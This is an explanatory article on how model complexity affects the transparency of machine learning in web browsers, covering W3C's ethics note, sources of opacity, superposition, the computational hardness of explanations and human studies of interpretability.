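# Model complexity and the transparency of machine learning in web browsers

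## What does transparency mean for a machine-learning model on the web?

In machine learning, a computer derives a rule from examples instead of a programmer writing it. Websites and browsers use machine learning to translate text, caption images, remove noise from calls and find people in a camera picture. The process produces a model, which can be hard to understand even for the people who made it. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops technical standards for the web, counts this among the risks of bringing machine learning into browsers. Its *Ethical Principles for Web Machine Learning* states, "Complexity is the enemy of transparency."

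Whether a simpler model is more transparent depends on what transparency covers. Simplifying a model can help if it is too complicated for people to follow, but not if the company that made it keeps it on a private server or the website's operator never tells users that a model is running.

### What a model is

To blur the room behind a caller, a video-call web page has to separate the caller from the room in every camera frame. Suppose it first shrinks each frame to 256 by 144 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so one frame is a list of 110,592 numbers. The model turns that list into 36,864 numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel, each estimating the probability that the pixel shows a person. Ordinary code then blurs every pixel with a low probability.

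Between the two lists lies a neural network, the kind of model behind most current uses. It consists of layers, and each layer consists of many small units that all do the same sort of sum. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and adds one more constant. Commonly it then replaces a negative result with zero:

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

With inputs of 0.8 and 0.1, weights of 0.5 and −2 and a constant of 0.1, the output is 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.1, or 0.3. Each layer's outputs become the next layer's inputs, and the last layer's outputs are the scores for the pixels. The weights and constants are technically called parameters, though people often call all of them weights.

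Training sets the weights, so nobody chooses them by hand. The developer collects many frames in which people have marked the outline of the person, and starts the network with random weights. A program runs the frames through the network, measures how far the scores are from the marked outlines, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this many times, until the errors are small and the developer stops. In *AI & the Web*, a W3C staff report from early 2024, Hazaël-Massieux quotes an international standard that describes machine learning this way, as a "process of optimizing model parameters through computational techniques".

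Inference means running the trained model on new input. The video-call page does this for every frame, perhaps thirty times a second, without changing the model's weights.

Knowing how a model was made is different from knowing what it computes. Someone with the weights and the list of layers can repeat the computation but knows almost nothing about the model's origins, because the file doesn't record details such as whose faces were in the training frames.

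### Where the W3C's sentence comes from

The Web Machine Learning Working Group, which W3C launched in 2021, writes specifications that let web pages run models efficiently. The main one, the Web Neural Network API (WebNN), lets a page run a neural network on the device's own hardware. The group's charter also required it to write a note on ethics.

The working group based its principles on the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. James Fletcher, who led work on responsible AI at the BBC, helped draft the group's principles. In *Background on review & brainstorm session on Ethical Web Machine Learning*, a video for reviewers of the draft, he explains that the group lacked the resources for a wide consultation of its own and wanted to build on someone else's. W3C counts more than a hundred sets of AI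 principles worldwide, and the group looked for one with global support, good coverage and a fit with W3C's existing values. In W3C's account, all 193 UNESCO member states had adopted the Recommendation after a consultation that included non-Western countries. The Recommendation has four values and ten principles. The working group added an eleventh principle, autonomy, and adapted the guidance under each one to the web.

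Fletcher's video invited reviewers to sessions where they would brainstorm concrete harms under each principle and ways to mitigate them. The resulting risk register is openly unfinished, and many entries have only an invitation to contribute in place of mitigations. Risk TE-R2, under "Transparency and explainability," has just two sentences. The first is the sentence calling complexity the enemy of transparency, and the second is "ML models are complex and getting more complex over time." W3C does not define complexity there and cites no study, and the entry reads more like a remark from a workshop than a finding.

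The document is also not binding. W3C (2022) described the first version, published on 28 June 2022, as a Group Draft Note for guidance only, not endorsed by W3C or its member organisations and to be cited only as work in progress. The version that W3C (2024) published on 8 January 2024 was still a Draft Note. The register includes the statement "We can't force developers to follow these principles and guidelines" and, in a separate entry, an acknowledgement that the working group has very little control over models. By contrast, W3C's general principles for the web, which also cover transparency, have a firmer standing because W3C made them its first official Statement.

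The note has not been a priority recently. At W3C's *Web & AI IG meeting* (2026) in February, Anssi Kostiainen, who chairs the working group, said that the group had recently concentrated on technical work, but that there was strong interest in reviving the ethics note, which needed more review. When asked how the principles enter the group's daily work, he said that technical specifications such as WebNN refer to the principles, which are in a separate document. A day later, ruoxiran opened a discussion, *Advancing Ethical Principles for Web Machine Learning* (2026), on how the two W3C groups now responsible for the note could coordinate better.

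### What transparency covers

W3C uses "transparency" broadly to mean that users and other affected people have the information they need to make informed decisions about machine learning. It divides transparency into three components, which it takes from earlier academic work.

- Traceability: the people who develop or deploy a system document their goals, definitions, design choices and assumptions. For the blur model, one such definition is whether a headset or a cup in the caller's hand counts as part of the person.
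- Communication: the same people are open about how they use machine learning and about its limits. The video-call page might tell callers that a model processes their camera picture and that it works badly in dim light.
- Intelligibility: people can understand and monitor the system's behaviour well enough for their own goals.

Whether a model is intelligible thus depends on what a person needs to know about it, and the same network can be intelligible to a video caller but not to a developer. A caller who wants to hide a messy room needs to know whether the background blur is reliable, and a few minutes of trying it out may be enough. A developer who gets complaints about vanishing arms has to find out what in the picture causes the error. An auditor might want to establish that the model does not fail more often on dark skin, which takes a large and varied set of test pictures.

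The division already narrows the claim in TE-R2. A developer can document the purpose of a very large model, and announce that a page uses it, about as easily as with a small one. Complexity directly reduces intelligibility. It may also reduce traceability, since nobody can read billions of training documents to describe them, but it is rarely the reason a notice is missing or a design document was never written.

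Publishing more information doesn't guarantee that users will understand a model either. The register lists another risk, that developers will implement transparency in a form that makes no sense to users. For example, a page could let users download all of a model's weights without helping them understand it.

Interpretability and explainability are used inconsistently. W3C defines interpretability as the extent to which one can observe cause and effect within a system, and explainability as the extent to which one can explain its internal mechanics in human terms. By these definitions, a developer who darkens the picture and sees the blur spread over the caller's shoulder is relying on interpretability, while one who can say what the fifth layer contributes is relying on explainability. Other writers define the two words differently, and some treat them as synonyms, so arguments that depend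 on them are easily confused. Intelligibility is a more stable term for understanding. A separate term, inspectability, is needed for the practical possibility of obtaining a model and examining its parts, whether or not one then understands them. Opacity is the lack of transparency from any cause.

### Burrell's three sources of opacity

The standard account of what causes opacity comes from the researcher Jenna Burrell, who distinguished three causes in 2016. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) summarises them as follows. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies or states, which protects them and may also allow them to deceive. The second is a lack of technical skill, because reading and writing code are specialist skills. The third is a mismatch between how the algorithms work, optimising over a very large number of dimensions at once, and how people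 reason. *Data over dialogue* (2025), an article on AI in medicine, quotes Burrell's phrase for the human side of this mismatch, "the demands of human-scale reasoning and styles of semantic interpretation".

The blur model's input has 110,592 dimensions, meaning quantities that vary independently. A person who explains why a picture shows a caller in front of a bookcase uses a handful of concepts, such as a head, a shoulder or a shelf. Training adjusts the weights to reduce an error across all the numbers together, and it does not require the intermediate results to correspond to heads and shelves.

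All three causes can affect a single product. The company behind the video-call page may refuse to release its model. Even if it does, most callers cannot read the file. A specialist can, but may find millions of weights with no evident meaning. To separate the causes, suppose a competent engineer has the full model, its code and as much time as needed. Secrecy and lack of skill no longer apply, so whatever the engineer still cannot understand comes from the mismatch, and only that part is due to complexity.

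As *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) recounts, Burrell argued that one has to recognise the different forms of opacity in order to match each to the measures, technical or otherwise, that could prevent harm. Later works do not fully agree on the matches. *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) recommends education and independent expert advisers to address the lack of skill. For the mismatch, it favours replacing the model with one that people can interpret, even if it is less accurate. *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) holds that explanations added to the system can deal with both problems, so the complex model can stay. Both works regard secrecy as hard to remove because companies and governments have an interest in it, and the 2018 paper adds that in some cases removing it may not even be desirable.

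Some authors use "opacity" only for the mismatch, as *Data over dialogue* does after its opening pages. That usage is too narrow for the web, where visitors encounter secrecy and the lack of skill first.

Users may also not know that a model is running. This problem is simpler, fits none of the three very well, and does not depend on how many weights the model has. W3C observes in its register that browsers do not ask for consent before a page uses JavaScript or the graphics interfaces WebGL and WebGPU, and that a page can perform machine learning with any of them. Browsers could prompt for each, but W3C notes in the same entry that people who face too many requests stop thinking about them, so asking more often might produce fewer informed decisions.

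### The "view source" custom

The web has its own tradition of transparency. A browser must download a page's code before displaying it, so the reader already has a copy. This code includes HTML for the text and structure, CSS for the appearance, and JavaScript for the page's behavior. *The Spirit of “View Source”* (Nielsen) describes how right-clicking a page in Chrome, Firefox or Edge and choosing "View Page Source" opens a new tab with the HTML exactly as it arrived over the network. Dash (2018), in *The missing building blocks of the web*, recalls this as the basic way people learned to build pages during the web's first years.

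W3C turned the custom into a principle. In its *Ethical Web Principles*, under the heading "The web is transparent", W3C promises that it will always be possible to "determine how a web application was built and how the code works", and to inspect web applications for security and privacy. In a talk on the document, *W3C TAG Ethical Web Principles*, O'Connor (2022) connects the principle with the original idea of a web that everyone could write as well as read. The note on machine learning repeats the promise almost word for word, with "web ML application" in place of "web application". It adds demands that go well beyond reading code. Researchers and civil society groups should be able to audit systems for bias, and users should learn when machine learning informs a significant decision and get the reasons for any decision that affects their rights.

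View source had limits long before neural networks arrived in browsers. *Right Click View Source*, an essay from the makers of htmx, a programming library for web pages, describes two. Visitors have never been able to read the code that runs on a site's server, and the code they do receive has become much harder to read. In 2000, nearly all the source of Google's home page fitted into one screenshot. A similar screenshot from 2023 shows roughly a hundredth of it, and even an experienced developer would struggle to understand that part. This is only one page, the htmx project has an interest in simpler ones, and the essay grants that the newer page does far more. Still, the example shows that code written by people can become much harder to understand even though anyone can still inspect it.

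The gap is wider with a neural network. Even in a tangled program, somebody had a purpose for most of the lines, and names and comments often record some of it. A weight of −2 in the blur model has no comment, because nobody put it there for a reason that a comment could state. W3C's promise covers how the code works, but a neural network's code is easy to understand, since it multiplies and adds, and the weights determine the network's behaviour. Browsers' developer tools, the built-in panels for examining a page's code, do not read neural networks either, which W3C lists as a separate risk.

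### Three ways a model reaches the user

How far view source can apply to a model depends on where the model runs. Hazaël-Massieux distinguishes models that run on the server from models that run on the user's side, which are provided by either the browser or the web application. Mixtures exist, but they were marginal in early 2024.

The browser downloads the weights of a page-supplied model together with the page's code, and runs inference on the visitor's device. The visitor therefore has both the model file and the code that prepares its input and uses its output. On the video-call page, someone could save the blur model, run it on pictures they choose and look at every layer.

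The browser maker may instead install a model on the device, for the browser's own features or for websites to call. For example, websites can use the Prompt API to send text, images or audio to a browser-supplied language model. The user has only the model file. The code that runs the model is part of the browser, so View Source on a web page shows the request to the model but not how the browser carries it out.

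When a web page uses a remote model, it sends the camera frame or typed question to a server and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the provider's machines. View source has always had the same limit, since it shows the code sent to the browser but not the program running on the server. Burrell's mismatch may well be present in the remote model, but outsiders cannot inspect the weights, so a model with ten of them would be just as closed as one with ten billion.

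The three routes also differ in what happens to the user's data. Inference on the device can keep camera pictures inside the browser, which W3C counts as a privacy benefit, whereas a remote model has to receive them. However, W3C notes in its register that large models may serve people with slow connections badly, because each visitor has to download the file first, and suggests smaller versions as a partial remedy. A developer who wants the larger model therefore has a reason to leave it on a server. Complexity can then reduce transparency indirectly, because users cannot inspect a model that is never sent to them.

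## Why is a large neural network hard to understand?

Burrell described a mismatch between a network's arithmetic and human reasoning. Even a skilled person with a model's complete file and plenty of time faces this mismatch.

### Following the whole computation

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) uses the term "simulatability" for the strictest test of understanding. A model passes if a person can work through every calculation from the input and parameters to the output in a reasonable time.

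A very small neural network passes easily. This one has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each either 0 or 1, and two hidden units, h₁ and h₂:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is a rule that replaces negative numbers with zero. There are only four possible inputs, so a reader can check them all.

| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
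| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on. A reader can also explain how the network computes this: h₁ counts the inputs that are on, h₂ is 1 only if both are on, and the output is the count, minus 2 if both are on. The network has nine parameters, including the constants that are zero, so reading them at one per second takes nine seconds.

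A 4-gigabyte model file holds about 4 billion weights if each takes up 8 bits. A person reading one weight a second, day and night, would need about 127 years to read them all. A model that writes text normally uses its weights again for every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, so working out a 100-token answer by hand, at one multiplication a second, would take more than 12,000 years. Lipton grants that "reasonable" time is subjective, but argues that human cognition is so limited that people can only disagree about it by several orders of magnitude. A model with 4 billion parameters is more than eight orders of magnitude larger than one with nine.

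The number of parameters and the number of steps can differ a lot, and Lipton suggests treating them as two kinds of simulatability. His example is the decision tree, a model that makes predictions through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree that is 20 questions deep can contain over a million questions, but each prediction uses only 20 of them. Image models often take far more steps than they have parameters, because many of them slide a small filter across the picture and reuse the same weights at every position. In the blur model, a filter that covers three by three pixels in three colours has just 27 weights, but applying it at all 36,864 positions takes almost a million multiplications. At one multiplication a second, applying one filter to one camera frame would take eleven and a half days.

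Other kinds of model share these difficulties. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not interpretable by nature, and that a big enough one could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a person could not work out a model's decision by thought alone if the model had a very large number of simple rules.

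But a person who cannot hold ten thousand rules in mind may still understand each one. Lipton calls this property decomposability, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a simulatable model is always decomposable, but a decomposable model may be too big to think about as a whole. If large neural networks were decomposable, the 127 years would matter much less, because people could study only the part they needed.

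### Inputs that change each other's effect

Decomposability is easiest to see in a model that adds up separate contributions. In y = 3x₁ + 2x₂, raising x₁ by 1 adds 3 to y, whatever the value of x₂. A generalised additive model extends this by giving each input its own curve and adding up their heights. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) attributes the readability of such models to the lack of interactions between inputs. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) counts additive models as decomposable even when they are computationally complex, because a person can plot and examine each input's effect separately.

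Even a linear model's weights need careful reading. In Lipton's example of a model that predicts flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy or weak immunity. The weight correctly describes the model's arithmetic but is a poor guide to how vaccination affects flu risk.

In the small network above, the effect of x₁ depends on x₂. Switching x₁ on raises the output from 0 to 1 if x₂ is off, and lowers it from 1 to 0 if x₂ is on. These two effects average to zero, even though nobody can predict the output without knowing x₁. No additive model can reproduce this behavior. If each input alone raised the output by 1 and the effects added up, switching both on would raise it to 2 instead of leaving it at 0.

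The ReLUs cause this. Without them, y would be (x₁ + x₂) − 2(x₁ + x₂ − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x₁ − x₂, and each input would always lower the output by 1. With them, whether h₂ responds to x₁ at all depends on x₂. The blur model has 110,592 inputs, so about 6.1 billion pairs might interact in this way, not counting groups of three or more. Presumably most of the pairs hardly matter, but the weights do not directly show which ones do.

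Adding layers multiplies the interactions. Let s = x₁ + x₂, where s ranges from 0 to 2. As s increases, the small network's output rises from 0 to a peak of 1 at s = 1, then falls back to 0. Doubling the output and feeding it into a copy of the same network as the new s produces a graph with two peaks, and a third copy produces four. Ten copies have only 20 hidden units in total, but their graph is a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces. A single layer of 20 such units could produce at most 21 pieces. With 30 copies, the number of pieces exceeds a billion.

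Still, the zigzag is easy to understand and can be described in one sentence, because somebody built it by repeating one part whose behaviour is known. A trained network can also fold its inputs over and over, but nobody designed its folds, so it may have no such short description.

### Units without a meaning of their own

Interactions would be less of an obstacle if each unit stood for something a person could name, such as "edge of a shoulder". Researchers have found some units like this in image networks, including units that respond to curves. But *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a study led from the AI company Anthropic, reports that such units seem rare in large language models, where a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

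One explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more internal features than it has dimensions. "Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrates this with very small networks trained on artificial data. One network had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When every example contained all the features, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two opposing pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

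Suppose the pentagon's five directions all have length 1 and only the first feature is present, at full strength. To read a feature, the network measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. The reading is 1 for the first feature, cos 72° (about 0.31) for its two neighbours, and cos 144° (about −0.81) for the other two. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. Subtracting 0.31 before the ReLU also removes the false readings for the neighbours, but it lowers the first feature's reading from 1 to 0.69.

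The scheme fails when features coincide. If the first and third features are both present at full strength, they nearly cancel each other and each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. After the subtraction, only the absent feature is left. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more of the five coincide in about 8% of cases, compared with about 0.1% if each is present 1% of the time. Elhage and colleagues argue that networks use superposition for rare features because the errors are infrequent and the benefit of storing extra features is larger. In their experiments, networks without a ReLU never used superposition, since nothing filtered out the false readings.

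The network is hard to read because neither of the two stored numbers has a meaning by itself. The first number is 1 for the first feature, 0.31 for the second and fifth, and −0.81 for the third and fourth. If it is 0.31, the second feature may be present, or the fifth, or a weak version of the first. The features are directions across several units, and the file doesn't list these directions, so a reader has to look for them.

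More dimensions leave far more room for features to overlap in this way. A space of n dimensions has only n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions at nearly right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues hypothesise that real networks are noisy simulations of much larger networks in which every feature has its own unit. They also warn that it is very unclear how much of what they saw in toy networks applies to real ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, notes that research on superposition often relies on toy models. It also describes an attempt to train networks with less superposition, which made more units readable but others less so. Other methods try to separate the overlapping features after training.

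Superposition complicates the link between a network's size and its opacity because it arises when a network has more features to represent than dimensions. In toy networks where features far outnumbered dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features stored, so the ratio of features to dimensions stayed the same. A network with more dimensions than useful features could in principle give each feature its own unit. A small model compressed to run in a browser could therefore have units that are harder to interpret than those of a larger model.

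### How hard it is to compute an explanation

A computer could search the network for a short explanation so that people don't have to read it themselves. Computational complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, can help show how hard this search is. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) summarises the idea that a kind of model is interpretable if a computer can derive explanations for it efficiently.

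Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, applied this to models that take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no output. Imagine a web shop whose model accepts or refuses an order on the basis of 50 such inputs. There are about 1.1 quadrillion possible orders, too many to try one by one. The paper covers four questions that a customer or auditor might ask:

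- Minimum change: could changing at most k of the answers reverse the decision?
- Minimum sufficient reason: is there a set of at most k answers that guarantees the decision, whatever the other answers are?
- Checking a sufficient reason: does this particular set of answers guarantee the decision?
- Counting completions: if some answers are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest does the model accept?

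They compared three kinds of model. A perceptron is a linear model that adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold. A free binary decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches can merge and in which no path tests the same input twice. The multilayer networks consist of ReLU units like those above.

| Question | Linear model | Decision diagram | Multilayer network |
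|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Minimum sufficient reason | polynomial time | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Counting completions | #P-complete | polynomial time | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size, such as its square or cube, and computer scientists treat this as feasible. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most experts believe none exists. A coNP-complete problem is similar, except that a computer can quickly check a counterexample rather than a solution. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, since even checking a proposed solution may be infeasible. #P-complete problems require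 counting all the solutions, and experts believe they are the hardest in the table.

In a linear model, the smallest change that reverses the decision is easy to find because the effects add up. If the model accepted the order, the computer sorts the answers by how much each contributes to the total and flips the largest contributors first. If flipping the top k doesn't reverse the decision, flipping any other k won't either. This method fails in a multilayer network, where flipping two inputs can undo the effect of flipping one, as in the small network above. Barceló and colleagues also show that ReLU units can act as logic gates. The unit h₂ is an "and" gate, and ReLU(1 − x) is a "not" gate. A network can therefore encode any logical puzzle, and explaining its output can be as hard as solving the puzzle.

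The table mostly supports the common belief that simple models are easier to interpret, but some tasks are hard even for simple models. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for an ordinary decision tree. Counting completions is in the same complexity class for linear models as for networks, though a computer can approximate the count efficiently only for linear models. Finding the minimum change is also harder in a network of 36 layers than in one of 6, provided that the weights have few digits and that an unproven assumption, of a type common in the field, holds. The gap in layers is wide because the proof is too coarse to separate, say, 6 layers from 7.

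A change that reverses the decision is also called a counterfactual explanation. In *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI*, Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) reviewed the results on these explanations and found that they are often hard to compute. They also proved that, under certain assumptions, even approximating them is hard.

Some questions about a network are easier. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) looked for sets of inputs that, when held fixed, keep the output unchanged with at least a given probability. Explaining one decision this way remains hard, even for decision trees. But if the probability is an average over a fixed collection of data, a computer can find a set with no superfluous inputs in polynomial time, even for a neural network. Holding one more input fixed can never lower the average, so the computer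 can start with all the inputs and drop them one at a time until it can drop no more without making the average too low. For a single decision, holding one more input fixed can lower the probability, so a set may still contain superfluous inputs even when no single input can be dropped. The web shop could therefore learn which questions matter across its past orders more easily than it could tell one customer, with the same guarantee, why it refused an order.

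These explanations all concern inputs, but an engineer may want to know which part of the network produces a certain behaviour. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied the search for a circuit, a subset of the network's units that reproduces the behaviour on its own. A set of 100 units has about 10³⁰ subsets. Finding a circuit of at most a given size is NP-complete if the circuit has to match the network on one input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if it has to match on every possible input. The problem remains hard when the network is shallow, and when a circuit close to the smallest is acceptable. They also found that the smallest sufficient reason is already hard to find in networks with a single hidden layer.

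Finding a quasi-minimal circuit is a more modest goal, and it is feasible. Adolfi and colleagues define such a circuit as one that reproduces the output and contains at least one known unit whose removal breaks it. Researchers can find one by switching off units one after another until the output changes. The units that were still on just before that step form the circuit, though many of them may contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think that popular search methods, which remove one component at a time, find circuits of this kind, and that this helps explain why the resulting circuits are often larger than necessary or fail on new inputs.

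All the hardness results are about worst cases. They show that no efficient method works for every network of a given kind, assuming the standard beliefs about these complexity classes are right. The blur model could be one of the easy networks, because nobody trained it to encode logical puzzles. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure, though they read the experiments so far as evidence against it. Small cases are also manageable, since a computer can try all 1,048,576 combinations of 20 yes-or-no inputs.

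An explanation that is easy to compute can still be hard to understand. A computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason for a linear model with 110,592 inputs, but the answer might be a list of 40,000 inputs. Barceló and colleagues say their notion of interpretability is not the definitive one, since most definitions refer to people. The results are best taken as limits on guaranteed explanations, and they don't show whether a rougher explanation would satisfy a particular customer.

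### What particular designs add

The multilayer networks in these proofs are simpler than the models behind current language features. Most of these models are transformers, which alternate ordinary layers of units with a step called attention. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) characterises transformers as performing parallel computation of fixed depth on continuous numbers, unlike programs that process symbols one after another. Someone who examines a transformer will therefore not find a sequence of logical steps to follow.

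Attention also makes the effective weights depend on the input. For each token, the network scores every token it can draw on, turns the scores into shares that add up to 1, and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. If two tokens score 2 and 0, the usual formula gives them shares of 88% and 12%. If the user replaces the second token with one that scores 4, the first token's share drops to 12%, even though the first token and the weights in the file are unchanged. A text of 1,000 tokens can produce up to a million shares, and a transformer repeats the process in many parallel units, called heads, and in many layers.

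*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) rules out, in the worst case, any large shortcut that avoids working through every head. If the list of numbers for each token is as long as the text, computing all the heads together takes essentially as much work as computing each separately. The proof does not cover typical inputs.

In a mixture-of-experts model, part of each layer is split into many blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Like the decision tree with a million questions, the model is far larger than the part that runs. If the router picks 2 of 64 experts, there are 2,016 possible pairs in every layer, and a token can take about 10⁶⁶ routes through 20 layers. Despite their name, experts aren't assigned recognisable specialities in training. An engineer with access to the model can still record which experts ran,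 and that record is more definite than most of what can be said about the workings of a network.

Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, which shrinks the file but does not simplify the computation. At 4 bits per weight, a 4-gigabyte file still holds 8 billion weights, which would take over 250 years to read at one per second. Quantisation also rounds the weights, so 0.137 might become 0.125, and the copy in the browser differs slightly from the model the developer trained. Most outputs may be the same, but an explanation or test result for the original does not automatically apply to the copy.

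Many products chain several models. A video-call page might use one model to remove noise from the sound, another to turn speech into text and a third to translate the text. If the translation is wrong, the cause could be in any of the three, or in how one model handles another's typical errors. W3C notes in its risk register that web pages already mix code and content from many parties, and that adding black-box models makes it harder to track who is accountable for what. Hazaël-Massieux also points to systems that combine a model with content they load from the web in real time. Such a system's answers can change overnight because a web page changed, even if the model's weights stay the same. Chains are easier to inspect in one respect, because an engineer can read the text that passes from the speech model to the translation model and, on seeing a wrong word there, know where to look.

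### Does complexity defeat transparency?

The claim that complexity is the enemy of transparency is older than W3C's note. In a comment to Bloomberg News that the think tank ITIF (2018) republished, Nick Wallace said that for a person to find a model transparent, "it needs to be kept within a certain level of complexity". He argued that the more abstractions and data points there are, the harder it is to sit down, read through everything and scrutinise the decision. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

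1. A model is transparent only if people can understand it.
2. People can understand a model only if they can follow its whole computation.
3. People can follow only a limited number of steps.
4. Large models take many more steps than that.

The reading-time arithmetic supports the claims about human limits and large models. The premise that transparency requires understanding holds for intelligibility but not for the other two components of transparency. The argument's main weakness is its assumption that understanding requires following the whole computation, since by that standard nobody would understand any large piece of software.

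A web browser consists of tens of millions of lines of code. Reading 30 million lines at one per second would take almost a year without a break, so the engineers who maintain browsers don't read all of it. They rely on modules, which are parts with a name, a stated purpose and a narrow connection to the rest. An image decoder, for example, takes the bytes of a file and returns pixels. If photos look garbled, an engineer can check the decoder and ignore the password manager, and can test the decoder alone by feeding it known files. Elhage and colleagues write that if a neural network can be split into features that make sense independently, we can similarly reason about it "without fitting the whole thing in our heads".

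Names, like boundaries, affect how easily people can understand a program. Website operators often shorten the names in their JavaScript to save bandwidth, turning something like "shippingCost" into "a". The program still does the same calculations, but people find it much harder to read. So even ordinary code can be opaque for reasons besides complexity.

The comparison with software refutes the argument as stated, but it doesn't show that neural networks are transparent. A network has visible parts, such as layers and attention heads, but these are parts of its architecture, and knowing that a unit is in the fifth layer reveals little about what it contributes. Units can also have many connections. In a fully connected layer, a unit may receive numbers from a thousand others. Because of superposition, a single unit may also take part in many unrelated tasks.

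Trained networks may contain modules that nobody has labelled yet, but researchers who look for them have to draw the boundaries themselves. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) explains that researchers first choose the smallest parts they will consider, assume that each performs only one operation, and may then find several different circuits for the same behaviour, depending on how they carry out the analysis. Software engineers can also disagree about how a program works, but they have the module boundaries that its programmers drew, and often the programmers' reasons.

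A better premise would be that people understand a model if they can either follow all of it or divide it into parts that make sense separately. By that standard, people can understand a huge additive model one curve at a time, but they may not be able to understand a network with a few hundred overlapping features. Complexity then makes a model hard to understand mainly when its parts are entangled. W3C's second sentence says that models are getting more complex over time, but this makes them harder to understand only if larger models are also more entangled or have too many separate parts for anyone to examine.

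## Do models become harder to understand as they grow?

Larger models have more parts to examine. GoogLeNet, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, has roughly 7,000 units. The 835 image models in a 2024 survey have more than 70 million units in total, an average of about 84,000 each. An engineer who spent five minutes on every unit would need about 15 working weeks for GoogLeNet and more than three years for the average model in the survey.

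It is less obvious whether each part also becomes harder to understand. Researchers have studied this mainly in image models, by testing whether people can tell what a single unit or internal feature responds to.

### Guessing what a unit responds to

Larger models might be easier to understand, for two reasons. Models trained on more pictures tend to make decisions that resemble people's, perhaps because they rely on features that people would recognise. A larger model also has more neurons, so it may need less superposition, in which the same neurons represent several features.

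Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, looked for such an effect in nine image models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for training and testing image classifiers, and others on 400 million pictures.

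Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly. Two new photographs appeared between these sets, and participants had to pick the one that activates the unit more. If the strongly activating images all show dogs' snouts and one of the new photographs contains a dog, the choice is easy. Someone who guesses is right half the time. In one version of the task the examples were real photographs, and in another they were synthetic pictures that a program generated to activate the unit as much as possible.

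The researchers recruited more than 1,900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and collected over 130,000 responses about 767 units. About 76,000 of the responses passed all the quality checks. With real photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. No model was easier to read than GoogLeNet, and the newest designs scored lower. The synthetic pictures helped less than real photographs for every model.

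The 80% score is limited evidence of understanding, because the two new photographs were the most extreme cases in all of ImageNet. For two of the models, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. The share of correct answers dropped sharply, and with synthetic pictures it fell almost to chance. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly, which is not much help to a developer who wants to know why the blur model fails on an ordinary frame.

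The study also covers a narrow range of sizes. Its largest model has 13 times as many parameters as its smallest, but a 4-gigabyte model in a browser can have 45 times as many as the study's largest. The researchers thought bigger models were unlikely to change the results much, but they did not test any.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Testing every unit of GoogLeNet in this way would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore uses a program instead of people to do the task. The program estimates how similar two pictures look to people. For each new photograph, it takes the average similarity to the strongly activating images and subtracts the average similarity to the weakly activating ones. Suppose the right photograph gets 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 and the wrong one gets 0.35 − 0.4 = −0.05.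 The right photograph then leads by 0.35. The program converts this lead into a probability of answering correctly, which is 50% when the lead is zero. A unit's score is its average probability over 20 such tasks.

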